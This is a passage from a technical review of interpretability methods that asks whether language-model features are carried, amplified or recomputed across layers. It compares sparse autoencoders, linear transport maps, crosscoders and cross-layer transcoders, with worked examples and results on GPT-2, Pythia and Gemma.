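
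Between layers 5 and 11 of GPT-2, chaining cosine matches through every layer in between was right in only 7.8 per cent of cases, compared with 20.0 per cent for matching the two layers directly. If each of the six steps were right 66.2 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would be right in $0.662^6 \approx 8.4$ per cent of cases. Matching errors could therefore account for most of the broken chains, even if many of the features persisted.

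### Predicting a later layer from an earlier one

The second kind of measurement needs no matching latents. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, predicted the stream of Gemma 2 2B at one layer from the stream at the same token $k$ layers earlier. They used a linear map with a constant offset:

$$\hat h_{L+k} = T h_L + b.$$

They then compared the actual and predicted scores for selected SAE features, using only tokens on which these features were active. They measured the match with $R^2$, the share of the variation in a score that the map predicts. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means the map does no better than always guessing the average.

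Many features at layer 10 had an $R^2$ above 0.95 when predicted from one or four layers earlier. Fewer features reached this level over longer distances or at later layers. Szablewski and Masiak suggest that early layers have room to add features without removing old ones, while later layers have to delete some to make space. At layer 21, predictions didn't get steadily worse with distance. The average prediction was worst from ten layers earlier and improved again from even earlier layers. Szablewski and Masiak can't yet explain this.

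They also replaced the actual stream with the predicted one at five of 256 tokens and let the model continue. They compared the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from setting the stream to zero at those tokens. The replacement did less than 1.2 per cent as much damage for distances of less than five layers, and 7.1 per cent as much for ten layers. Over short distances, a linear map can therefore supply nearly all that the model needs at these tokens.

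To estimate how many directions take part in this linear relationship, Szablewski and Masiak used the effective dimension

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^4},$$

where $\rho_i$ is the correlation between the $i$-th pair of best-matching directions in the two streams. For layer 10, it was 2,198 out of 2,304 for neighbouring layers and 1,291 for layers ten apart. But this number mainly reflects how evenly the correlations are distributed. It would be 2,304 if all correlations were 1, and also if all of them were 0.5. It should therefore not be read as the number of directions that the model leaves unchanged.

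The results for late layers seem to conflict. Features there were harder to predict linearly, but in the feature-flow study, a growing share came from the earlier stream alone. Both studies used Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope SAEs, so a difference between models can't be the reason, but their criteria differ. The feature-flow criterion is whether a similar latent was already active, while $R^2$ measures how well the earlier stream predicts the feature's exact strength. Both results could be right if late layers often adjust the strength of features already present. This would fit the finding by Csordás and colleagues that layers in the second half tend to strengthen what is in the stream. But Szablewski and Masiak used different features for each target layer and caution that the averages may not be directly comparable.

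### Why a good prediction doesn't prove that a feature was carried

For a feature with direction $v$, the predicted score is

$$v \cdot (T h_L + b) = (T^{\top} v) \cdot h_L + v \cdot b.$$

The map therefore reads the earlier stream along $T^{\top} v$, a direction that can differ completely from $v$. A high $R^2$ shows that a linear probe at the earlier layer can predict the later score, but not that the feature was already there.

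Suppose that after layer 3, the residual stream contains 2 units along a direction for cold food and 1 unit along another for rude staff, but nothing along the direction $v$ for negative sentiment. Layer 4 adds the two values and writes 3 units along $v$. If it does this for every review, a linear map from the stream after layer 3 can perfectly predict the value along $v$ after layer 4, even though layer 4 computed the feature. Ablating $v$ after layer 3 would therefore remove nothing, because layer 4 has not yet written the feature.

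Szablewski and Masiak acknowledge that their maps can't distinguish a feature that an earlier layer passed on from one that later layers formed as a linear combination of earlier features. As a result, the maps underestimate how many features are new. If each layer multiplies a feature's score by a constant factor, the amplified feature is also perfectly predictable.

Even nonlinear computation can be partly predictable. Take a feature that is 1 if two independent properties are both present and 0 otherwise. If each property is present with probability $p$, the best linear prediction from the two has

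$$R^2 = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

This value is 0.18 for properties present in a tenth of texts and 0.67 for properties present in half. It exceeds 0.95 only if both properties are present in more than about 90 per cent of texts. Values above 0.95 are therefore hard to explain as this kind of computation from rare, independent properties, but intermediate values leave the question open.

A low $R^2$ is ambiguous too, because the maps use only one token's stream. For instance, Gemma 2B computes grammatical number at the subject's token, and an attention head in layer 13 then copies it to the last token. A map that reads only the last token before layer 13 may fail to predict it. Szablewski and Masiak would then count the feature as newly formed, unless they also included other tokens.

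The table compares what the measurements should show if the earlier layer contains the feature, its first contribution or its intermediate feature.

| Case | Same direction later? | Same inputs later? | Linearly predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Re-encoded | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amplified | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the factor is constant |
| Jointly computed | Yes | Partly | If the earlier stream already contains the later layers' evidence in linear form |
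| Computed in steps | No | Only if both features occur together | If the step is nearly linear |

A carried feature and an amplified one can look the same in all three columns, because cosine similarity ignores size and a linear map can adjust for it. We can distinguish them by comparing the scores themselves. A jointly computed feature can also pass all the tests if its contributions usually occur together. We could then distinguish it from an amplified feature only with an intervention.

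### What the prediction leaves out

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, use linear prediction to train better SAEs. They fit a linear map with an offset between two selected layers and train the later SAE only on what the map fails to predict:

$$r_{L+k} = h_{L+k} - (A h_L + c).$$

The idea is that ordinary SAEs at different layers waste capacity by relearning the same predictable content. The method adds the prediction back to the SAE's output to reconstruct the full residual stream.

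In Pythia-1.4B, with SAEs for layers 0, 6, 12 and 18, the new SAEs recovered 78 to 86 per cent of the stream's variance, depending on how many latents could fire, while ordinary SAEs recovered 82 to 90 per cent. But when Poduval and colleagues replaced the stream at all four layers with reconstructions from an unedited run, the model predicted better with the new SAEs. At the highest number of active latents, its prediction error was 2.398, close to the original model's 2.260. The new SAEs' dictionaries also contained slightly less duplication. With up to 80 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a latent and its most similar counterpart was 0.189, compared with 0.222 for ordinary SAEs.

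In a harder test, each replacement changed the stream that later SAEs received. In Pythia, the ordinary SAEs did better when few latents could be active, while the new ones did better when 160 or 320 could. In the larger Gemma-2-9B, with 160 active latents, the new SAEs increased the prediction error by 0.74 to 1.09, depending on the layers, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs.

These results suggest that separating out the linearly predictable part is useful, but doing so doesn't separate carried features from new ones. The predictable part also includes re-encoded features and new linear combinations. The remainder can include an existing feature whose strength a layer has changed nonlinearly, or one that attention has copied from another token.

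The distinction matters for ablation because a latent in one of these SAEs represents a departure from the prediction, so removing it leaves in place whatever the map already predicted about the same property. The new SAEs did worse in a test on Pythia of removing a misleading property without harming the information needed for a task. Poduval and colleagues suspect that removing their latents at several layers also removed useful information.

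### How an MLP turns one feature into another

Neither matching nor prediction shows which parts of a layer produce a new feature. The triples that Droste and colleagues collected in what they call a transition atlas do show this for MLPs, because each links an earlier feature and an MLP feature to the resulting one. To find promising triples, they calculated an interaction score:

$$I = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[z \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[z \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[z]}{\operatorname{std}(z)}.$$

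Here $z$ is the activation of the resulting feature, and $s$ and $u$ mean that the earlier feature and the MLP feature are active. Suppose $z$ averages 0.1 on all tokens, 0.5 when the earlier feature is active, 0.6 when the MLP feature is active, and 3 when both are. The numerator is then 2, because the resulting feature is much stronger when both are active than expected from the separate averages.

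The atlas contained 262,735 triples for layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Of these, 38,125 (14.5 per cent) were strong transitions, in which removing the MLP feature changed the resulting feature by at least two standard deviations. A search by direction would miss 88.0 per cent of the strong transitions with a cosine threshold of 0.7, and 62.1 per cent with a threshold of 0.4.

When the MLP feature and the resulting feature did have similar directions, the transition was usually strong. Of the 3,211 triples in which the two had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2 per cent were strong transitions. But those strong transitions made up only about 6 per cent of the total.

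Carried features are largely absent from the atlas, however common they may be in the model. To build it, Droste and colleagues ranked candidate triples by a product that includes how much the MLP changed the resulting feature, so a triple scores zero if the MLP does not change that feature.

A change of two standard deviations can also be small. If the standard deviation is computed over all tokens, as the formula suggests, a latent that rarely fires has a very small one compared with its strength when it does fire. For example, a latent that fires with a strength of 5 on one token in a thousand has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so a drop from 5 to 4.68 would count as strong. Some of the 38,125 transitions may therefore be small adjustments to a feature that also has other sources.

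The result for Gemma-3-4B was weaker. For the step from layer 21 to layer 22, Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 triples. They found 12,139 strong transitions, of which 53.6 per cent had both cosines below 0.7 and 18.9 per cent had both below 0.4. Picking the 30,000 triples with the most similar MLP and resulting features recovered 68.2 per cent of these transitions, while picking by the similarity between the earlier and resulting features recovered only 13.8 per cent. In this model, the direction of the MLP's output often indicates which feature the MLP will produce, but the direction of the earlier feature rarely does.

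The difference between the models could come from their size, the chosen layers, the selection of triples or the SAEs. Droste and colleagues trained their own SAEs for Pythia but not for Gemma. They also looked only at MLPs, so the atlas doesn't include features that attention brings in from other tokens.

In most of Pythia's strong transitions, the earlier feature was almost perpendicular to the resulting one, so ablating the resulting feature's direction before layer 8 would barely change the earlier feature. An edit before layer 8 would usually have to target the earlier feature, as with Paris and France in the Louvre example.

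## Do crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders show that many layers compute a feature?

Researchers who train a separate SAE for each layer have to match the latents across layers afterwards. Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) avoid this step because each latent covers several layers. A latent could have similarly large weights at ten layers whether all ten helped to compute the feature or one layer wrote it and the next nine left it unchanged.

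### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder reads the residual stream at several layers, computes one set of latent activations from all of them, and uses these activations to reconstruct the stream at every layer. In the basic version by Lindsey and colleagues,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} E_\ell h_\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = D_\ell z + b_\ell.$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, $z$ lists the latents' activations, $E_\ell$ and $D_\ell$ are the encoder and decoder weights for that layer, and $b$ and $b_\ell$ are constant offsets. On each token, latent $i$ has a single activation $z_i$ but a separate direction $d_{i,\ell}$ for each layer. Training minimises

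$$\sum_\ell \lVert h_\ell - \hat h_\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_\ell \lVert d_{i,\ell} \rVert.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second keeps the activations sparse. The penalty sums the lengths of a latent's directions across layers. A latent with length 1 at four layers therefore adds as much to the penalty as four latents with length 1 at one layer each. If the penalty used the length of the four directions joined into one vector, the latent would add only $\sqrt{4} = 2$ instead of 4. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum because it makes the loss comparable to that of separate SAEs and helps reveal features specific to a few layers.

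They covered several layers at once for two reasons. First, in cross-layer superposition, no single layer's output fully represents a feature. Second, separate SAEs learn duplicate latents for a feature that persists across layers. In their example, features 1 and 2 are in the stream from layer $L$ to layer $L+4$, and the MLPs of layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into feature 3. Separate SAEs would need 13 latents (five for feature 1, five for feature 2 and three for feature 3), while an ideal crosscoder would need only three.

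In this example, the stream carries features 1 and 2, and two layers together compute feature 3. The crosscoder still represents each feature with one latent that covers several layers. To tell carried features from computed ones, we have to look at how a latent's directions change from layer to layer.

### Gradual profiles and drifting directions

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs, one per layer. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than the SAEs, but at large budgets it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss. They concluded that much of the residual stream's content is linearly correlated across layers. Features carried in the stream would produce such correlations, but so would features that several layers re-encode or amplify.

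They then plotted the lengths $\lVert d_{i,\ell} \rVert$ of 50 randomly chosen latents. For most latents, the length peaked at one layer and fell on both sides, sometimes suddenly but often gradually. Many latents had considerable lengths at most or even all layers.

A gradual decline after the peak could simply be dilution as the stream grows. Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer's activations before training so that all layers counted about equally, so the length at a layer reflects the feature's share of the stream, not its score. If the stream grows, a carried feature's length would shrink from layer to layer. A flat profile would mean that later layers had strengthened the feature enough to offset the growth.

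A gradual rise before the peak could reflect either cross-layer superposition or amplification, as Lindsey and colleagues point out. In the restaurant example, negative sentiment had scores of 1, 2 and 4 after layers 2, 3 and 4 in both the amplified and the jointly computed case, so a crosscoder trained on such reviews would learn the same directions and lengths in both.

A crosscoder can also give a feature's latent a direction at layers before the feature exists. Suppose layer 2 writes "soup, served cold" along $u$, and layer 4 uses it to write negative sentiment along $v$. If the two usually occur together, one latent can reconstruct both, with a direction near $u$ at layers 2 and 3 and a component along $v$ from layer 4 onward. Negative sentiment would then appear to form at layer 2 and change direction at layer 4, although layer 4 computed it from a different feature.

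How well a latent fits individual texts may be more informative than its average profile. Because a latent has only one activation per token, its reconstructed scores at different layers always have the same ratio. This holds for an amplified feature with constant gains, but may not hold for a jointly computed feature, because the evidence varies from text to text. Suppose the scores after layers 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 2 and 4 in one review, but 0, 3 and 4 in another, where the food was fine and the waiter very rude. If the latent has the same activation for both reviews, its best reconstruction is 0.5, 2.5 and 4, which is wrong by half a unit at two layers. A single latent can represent joint computation well only if the layers contribute in fixed proportions, as they do for each pair in the seven-layer network.

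The latents' directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but most drifted substantially, even where the latent remained strong. One latent persisted throughout the model while its direction changed rapidly. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that residual connections don't simply relay these features. Most of the latents can't represent a single carried feature, because a carried feature would keep its direction. But drift doesn't show that several layers computed the feature, since re-encoding would also cause it.

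They also restricted each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss improved roughly linearly as they widened the window from one layer to all 18, so there was no typical number of layers that a latent needed.

### Old, shared and new features around one MLP

Lindsey and colleagues obtained more direct evidence about carried features from a crosscoder for a single MLP. Its encoder reads only the stream before the MLP, but its decoder reconstructs both this stream and the MLP's output. They compared the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors and found three clear groups. Old latents appeared almost only in the stream before the MLP, new latents appeared almost only in the MLP's output, and shared latents appeared in both.

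We would expect features that the stream carries past the MLP to appear as old latents, since the MLP adds nothing when they are active. New latents represent features that the MLP computes from other features. For shared latents, the MLP adds something to a feature already in the stream. Lindsey and colleagues looked at latents with 30 to 70 per cent of their total length in the output. The correlation between these latents' directions before and after the MLP was positive but weak on average, and it varied greatly. The MLP may amplify some of these features and re-encode others along a new direction.

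A feature that several layers compute can also appear in the shared group. If an earlier layer writes negative sentiment because of "cold" and the MLP adds more because of "rude", the latent for negative sentiment will have a direction in both places.

Barez and colleagues write that crosscoders distinguish features that persist unchanged from those that later computation modifies. This is largely true of a crosscoder around one MLP, but too strong for one trained on many layers of the residual stream. If the stream grows across layers, a feature with a flat profile and a constant direction can still have been amplified.

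### How many layers does a latent read?

Length profiles describe the decoder, but we can also ask which layers determine whether a latent fires. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, studied this in crosscoders for eight middle layers of GPT2-Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma2-2B. They define a latent's norm coherence as

$$c_i^{\mathrm{n}} = \frac{\sum_\ell \lVert d_{i,\ell} \rVert}{\max_\ell \lVert d_{i,\ell} \rVert}.$$

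For functional coherence, they set the crosscoder's input from one layer to zero and measure the average relative change in the latent's activation:

$$S_{i,\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{z_i - z_i^{(\ell = 0)}}{z_i}\right|\right], \qquad c_i^{\mathrm{f}} = \frac{\sum_\ell S_{i,\ell}}{\max_\ell S_{i,\ell}}.$$

Both measures range from 1, if a single layer accounts for everything, to 8, if all layers matter equally. A value of 2 can involve more than two layers. For example, a latent with a dependence of 0.8 on one layer and 0.2 on each of four others has a functional coherence of 2.

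In Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7, but functional coherence averaged only about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find cross-layer features, because most latents depend mainly on one or two layers.

However, functional coherence doesn't measure how many layers computed a feature. Suppose the residual stream carries a feature with a score of 4 through all eight layers. One encoder reads only the first layer with weight 1, while another reads each of the eight layers with weight 1/8. Both produce an activation of 4, but the first encoder has a functional coherence of 1 and the second has 8, although the language model is the same.

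A feature that several layers compute together can also have a functional coherence of 1. The residual stream at the last of the eight layers contains all earlier contributions, unless some layer has removed them, so an encoder can read the complete feature from that layer alone.

Demou and colleagues list a Gemma2-2B latent that detects digits, with a functional coherence of 1.0 and a norm coherence of 5.8. The token's embedding already determines whether it is a digit, so this information is probably available at all eight layers, and the encoder needs only one of them. Another latent, for verbs of advocacy such as "lobbying" and "pleaded", had a functional coherence of 7.1. Several layers may compute this feature, or the encoder may read it more reliably by averaging over layers.

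To increase functional coherence, Demou and colleagues derived the weights for all layers from a shared set of factors, so that a latent's weights at different layers were no longer independent. During training, they also set each layer's input to zero with probability $p$, but the crosscoder still had to reconstruct the original activations of all layers.

Masking favours latents that read many layers, even if one layer wrote the feature. For the carried feature above, let $p$ be 0.05. The encoder that reads one layer loses its entire activation of 4 when that layer is masked, which happens in 5 per cent of cases, so its average squared error is $0.05 \times 16 = 0.8$. The encoder that reads all eight layers loses only 0.5 for each masked layer, so its average squared error is about 0.135.

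In Pythia-410M, neither masking nor shared factors alone raised functional coherence much, but the two together roughly doubled it at $p = 0.05$. In a separate test with shared factors on the same model, functional coherence rose steadily with $p$, from about 2 without masking to about 4 at $p = 0.1$. The language model stayed the same, so the increase must come from the changes to the crosscoder.

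The new crosscoders also did better on other measures. For Gemma2-2B, a language model judged that 3,319 of their latents represented a meaningful concept, compared with 405 in the standard crosscoder. But reading more layers isn't always an advantage. When Demou and colleagues used the best single latent to classify texts, the average F1 score was 51.2 per cent for the standard crosscoder, 73.0 for the one with shared factors and masking, and 81.9 for the one with shared factors alone. Each figure comes from one training run.

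### What a cross-layer transcoder measures

A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the stream that the MLP reads, using sparse latents. It therefore models what the MLP computes, whereas an SAE models what the stream contains. A per-layer transcoder covers one MLP. In a CLT, each latent reads the stream at one layer and helps to predict the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. In the version by Ameisen and colleagues,

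$$z_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(E_\ell x_\ell), \qquad \hat m_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} D_{k \to \ell}\, z_k,$$

where $x_\ell$ is the stream that layer $\ell$ reads, $\hat m_\ell$ is the predicted MLP output, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The loss is

$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat m_\ell - m_\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell,i} \tanh\big(c\,\lVert D_{\ell,i} \rVert\, z_{\ell,i}\big).$$

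Here $D_{\ell,i}$ joins all of a latent's output directions into one long vector, and $c$ is a constant. This is the kind of penalty that is lower for one latent with outputs of length 1 at four layers than for four separate latents.

A CLT is better at detecting carried features than a crosscoder trained on the stream, because it predicts MLP outputs. If one MLP writes a feature and later layers don't change it, the later MLPs' outputs contain nothing for the latent to predict, so the latent needs a direction at only one layer. If the latent also has directions at later layers, later MLPs write something when it is active. Ameisen and colleagues found that some latents write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly all the way to the last layer, and most are in between. This suggests that MLPs often add to a feature after it first appears, but it doesn't show whether they read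 the feature or compute their contributions independently.

CLTs can hide amplification. Ameisen and colleagues traced how latents influence one another and the prediction on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which should continue with "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, they found a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The CLT replaced this chain with latents at layer 1. The average path to the prediction was 3.7 steps long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT.

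They explain such chains partly as a response to dilution, since the residual stream also grew in their 18-layer model. A CLT can represent all this amplification with a single latent, which makes the result easier to understand and prevents a missing latent at one layer from breaking the chain.

However, the CLT graph loses some of the model's causal structure. The per-layer graph showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced one another. The CLT graph didn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues write that if the model contains it, the CLT is unfaithful in this case. Someone who trusted the CLT graph might expect the later Copenhagen contributions to stay the same after an edit between two layers, although in the model they would shrink.

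### Edits over a range of layers

Editing a CLT latent at only one layer would miss its outputs at other layers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a method they call constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, change the latent's contribution to every MLP output in that range, and fix the MLP outputs at these new values. They then let the model run normally after the last layer of the range.

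This method is not suited to separating amplified from jointly computed features. If a latent writes to layers 2, 3 and 4 and we suppress it over all three, we remove its predicted contributions to all three MLP outputs. We don't learn whether removing layer 2's contribution alone would have stopped layer 3 from writing. Ameisen and colleagues have another method that recomputes latents within the range, but it uses the CLT to compute the new values, so they depend on how the CLT represents the model's mechanism.

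Constrained patching can still test whether an edit has the predicted effects in later layers. In a related test, Ameisen and colleagues removed latents one at a time on 20 prompts, and the effects on later latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. They also compared how the original model and its CLT-based replacement respond to small changes. The responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer after the change, but the errors grew considerably over further layers. A CLT may therefore describe the next layer's response fairly well without correctly predicting the response across ten layers.

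A single CLT latent also may not contain all of a feature. Ameisen and colleagues often found many latents with similar roles and had to group them by hand. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that removing single latents had no effect in most cases and attributes this to redundancy among the latents. The model may therefore still use a feature even if removing one of its latents has no effect.

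### A CLT that turns two steps into one

A CLT can predict every MLP output correctly and still describe the wrong mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small network that computes

$$(a \;\mathrm{XOR}\; b)\;\mathrm{AND}\;(c \;\mathrm{XOR}\; d).$$

Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they know how the network works. Its first MLP computes four intermediate features,

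$$\begin{aligned}
e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\
g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),
\end{aligned}$$

and its second MLP computes the answer,

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

For instance, if $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$ and $d = 1$, then $e$ and $h$ are 1, $f$ and $g$ are 0, and the answer is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If only one XOR is true, only one intermediate feature is 1 and the answer is 0. Each input, each intermediate feature and the answer has its own direction in the residual stream.

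The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both MLP outputs perfectly using only eight latents, all at the first layer, and none that read the stream before the second MLP. Four of the eight each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote directly to both MLP outputs. The CLT therefore made it look as if the second MLP computed the answer from the original inputs, in parallel with the first. In a per-layer transcoder, the latents for the second MLP instead read the intermediate features, as the MLP itself does.

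We can write down a one-step version of the answer ourselves:

$$i' = \sum_{\pm,\pm} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\pm(a-b) \pm (c-d) - 3\big),$$

where the sum covers all four combinations of signs. It gives the right answer for all 16 inputs, but it responds differently to an edit:

| Test | Two-step network | One-step version |
|---|---|---|
| $a=1,\ b=-1,\ c=-1,\ d=1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Same input, $e$ removed after the first MLP | 0 | 1 |
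| $a=1.5,\ b=-1.5,\ c=d=0$ | 1 | 0 |

In the real network, removing one intermediate feature removes the answer. Someone relying on the one-step account would expect this to have only a partial effect, because the second MLP would still compute the answer from the inputs. Constrained patching over both layers wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it would change both MLP outputs directly, as the CLT predicts, without testing whether the second depends on the first.

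The researchers argue that the sparsity penalty encourages this mistake. Once a latent is active, writing to additional layers adds little to the penalty. If one latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of $n$ layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{n}$, whereas $n$ separate latents that each write to one layer have a total length of $n$. For 16 layers, the lengths are 4 and 16. The tanh function changes the exact penalties, but one early latent that skips the intermediate features can still have the lowest penalty.

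They suggest penalising the length at each layer separately, as in the crosscoder loss. In an online discussion of the study, one commenter reported trying this on CLTs for Qwen 3 and seeing little change in how active latents were distributed over the layers. The experiment was small, but it suggests that how the loss penalises additional outputs may not be the whole explanation.

### Does an unfaithful mechanism matter if the outputs agree?

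In the same discussion, a commenter wrote that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy model with inputs other than 1 and −1. That might not be enough. For all inputs between −1 and 1, our one-step formula gives exactly the same answer as the network. The two differ only for some inputs outside this range, like the one in the last row of the table. (The trained CLT could differ from the formula on inputs it was not trained on.)

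Lange, one of the researchers, agreed that tests on new inputs would be useful but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two models could multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, even on new inputs, although their internal steps differed.

Another commenter pointed out that a single MLP could solve the toy task, and asked whether it mattered that the CLT had found such a solution. Lange replied that the network uses two steps, and that a CLT is meant to show how the model solved the task, not only to reproduce its outputs. The difference between one step and two matters for edits even if the outputs agree on every possible input, because an edit can put the stream into a state that no input produces.

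### The evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

The evidence from real language models is less direct because there is no known mechanism to compare with. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* compares a CLT with a set of per-layer transcoders, trained on GPT-2 small in closely matched ways. The CLT often had more than three times as many active latents at the first layer as at later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had a similar number at all layers.

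Researchers used existing transcoders to trace Gemma 2 2B's top prediction on several dozen prompts. With the cross-layer transcoder, almost all the contribution to the prediction came from latents in the first two layers. With the per-layer transcoders, the contribution grew steadily with depth.

Both results are consistent with skipped steps, but a CLT that correctly merged chains of amplification would also shift latents towards early layers, as in the Copenhagen example. The shift alone doesn't show that the CLT is wrong, but it does affect how we should interpret CLT results. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) used CLTs to trace what makes linear probes for concepts such as sentiment and truthfulness respond, and found a shared core of latents that appears early and persists through the network. The model may work this way, but the shift towards early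 layers could make such a core look larger or earlier than it is.

In a more specific example, Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT licence, a standard software licence it has memorised. The per-layer transcoders contained latents for words related to selling and others for lists of present-tense verbs. The researchers had a language model write 20 new prompts with such lists and 20 control prompts. The verb latents fired as expected on 11 of the 20 prompts with lists and on none of the controls. Steering against these latents changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on the verb form in an invented licence.

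The CLT had no apparent counterpart to the verb latents. Its graph connected the prediction mainly to latents in the first two layers, which suggested that the model retrieves a memorised phrase. The per-layer graph suggested instead that the model uses general knowledge of grammar and adds a small correction from memory.

A commenter objected that the CLT might have missed one feature. Lange replied that missing such features is the problem, and that the loss systematically encourages it. The toy model supports this argument, but one example doesn't show how often CLTs miss such features in language models. The researchers also acknowledge that the per-layer transcoders might be wrong and the CLT right. The steering results show that the verb direction can influence the model's output, but not that the model normally uses it as an intermediate step.

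Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder on a network that computes the absolute value of each element of its input separately. When one input appeared often in the training data, the transcoder learned a latent just for that input, although the network treats it like any other. This latent reduced the transcoder's total activity because it replaced three ordinary latents.

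Olah could largely fix this by also training the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes with each input. He cautions that a perfect match may be undesirable for models in superposition, because shared neurons blur the Jacobian. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured the match for six per-layer transcoders of Gemma 3 models. In late layers, the transcoders' Jacobians had a cosine similarity to the true Jacobian that was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than what a simple selection of the MLP's own neurons achieved.

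Better predictions don't necessarily favour the right account either. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs reproduced a language model's predictions better than per-layer transcoders with the same number of latents. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found the two about equally good in an image model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that if two mechanisms produce the same outputs, matching those outputs can't show which one a model uses.

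### Which results separate the cases?

The table shows what well-trained tools should find in the six-layer restaurant example, assuming that only MLPs write to the stream and that the stream's length stays about the same. The CLT latent reads the stream at layer 2.

| Case | Crosscoder trained on the stream | CLT latent |
|---|---|---|
| Carried | Appears at layer 2, then keeps its length and direction | Writes only to layer 2 |
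| Re-encoded | Changes direction at layer 4 | Writes $v$ at layer 2, then cancels it and writes $w$ at layer 4 |
| Amplified | Grows from layer 2 to layer 4 along $v$ | Writes along $v$ at layers 2, 3 and 4 |
| Jointly computed in fixed proportions | Grows from layer 2 to layer 4 along $v$ | Writes along $v$ at layers 2, 3 and 4 |
| Jointly computed in varying proportions | One latent fits poorly | Several latents, probably at different layers |
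| Computed in steps | One latent that changes direction, or separate latents for $u$ and $v$ | One latent that writes $u$ at layer 2 and $v$ at layer 4, or separate latents |

A CLT latent that writes to only one layer is fairly good evidence that later MLPs don't change the feature, although attention still may. A latent that writes to many layers is evidence that the feature isn't simply carried in the residual stream. Neither crosscoders nor CLTs can distinguish an amplified feature from one that several layers compute jointly in fixed proportions, and both can merge two steps of a computation into one latent.

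Per-layer transcoders can help find possible intermediate features and chains of amplification, but testing these candidates requires editing the original model. The researchers who built the XOR network recommend blocking the interaction between the layers instead of removing a whole neuron, much as Janiak and colleagues did with the erasing heads in GELU-4L.

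## When a feature is removed at one layer, do later layers write it again?

Researchers who remove a feature at one layer often find that a probe can detect it again a few layers later. The edit may have left part of the feature behind. Or the edit may have been complete, but later layers wrote the feature as they would have anyway, which can happen when several layers compute a feature together. Later layers may also have written more than usual in response to the removal.

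Two checks can separate these explanations, though few experiments include both. If a refitted probe still finds the feature at the edited layer, the edit was incomplete. If it doesn't, we can compare how much each later layer adds to the feature in the normal and edited runs. A layer that adds the same amount in both runs would have written the feature anyway, while one that adds more in the edited run is responding to the edit.

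### Did the edit remove the whole feature?

In Jiang's small four-layer models, which included transformers and recurrent networks, probes refitted after a single-direction ablation stayed within 0.02 of their original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Most of the variable remained after the ablation, so later layers did not have to write it again.

Incomplete removal also made it look as if the models hardly used representations that they relied on. In one task, the model tracked whether a string of bits had contained an odd number of ones so far, and in another, the result of a series of permutations. Removing one direction lowered the models' performance above chance by at most 4.9 per cent. Jiang then repeatedly trained a new probe and removed its direction, up to 100 times in a stream of 128 dimensions. This lowered the transformers' performance by 94.5 per cent on the first task and 96.8 per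 cent on the second. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by only 0.1 and 3.9 per cent.

However, removing so many directions can itself do damage. In a third task, where the model tracked how deeply brackets were nested, removing 100 random directions reduced the transformer's performance by 58.6 per cent. A fairer comparison for this task is to remove 32 directions, which reduced performance by 82.9 per cent when probes chose them and by 3.8 per cent when they were random. In larger pretrained models, removing even 256 directions reduced the probe to chance in only 4 of 16 runs.

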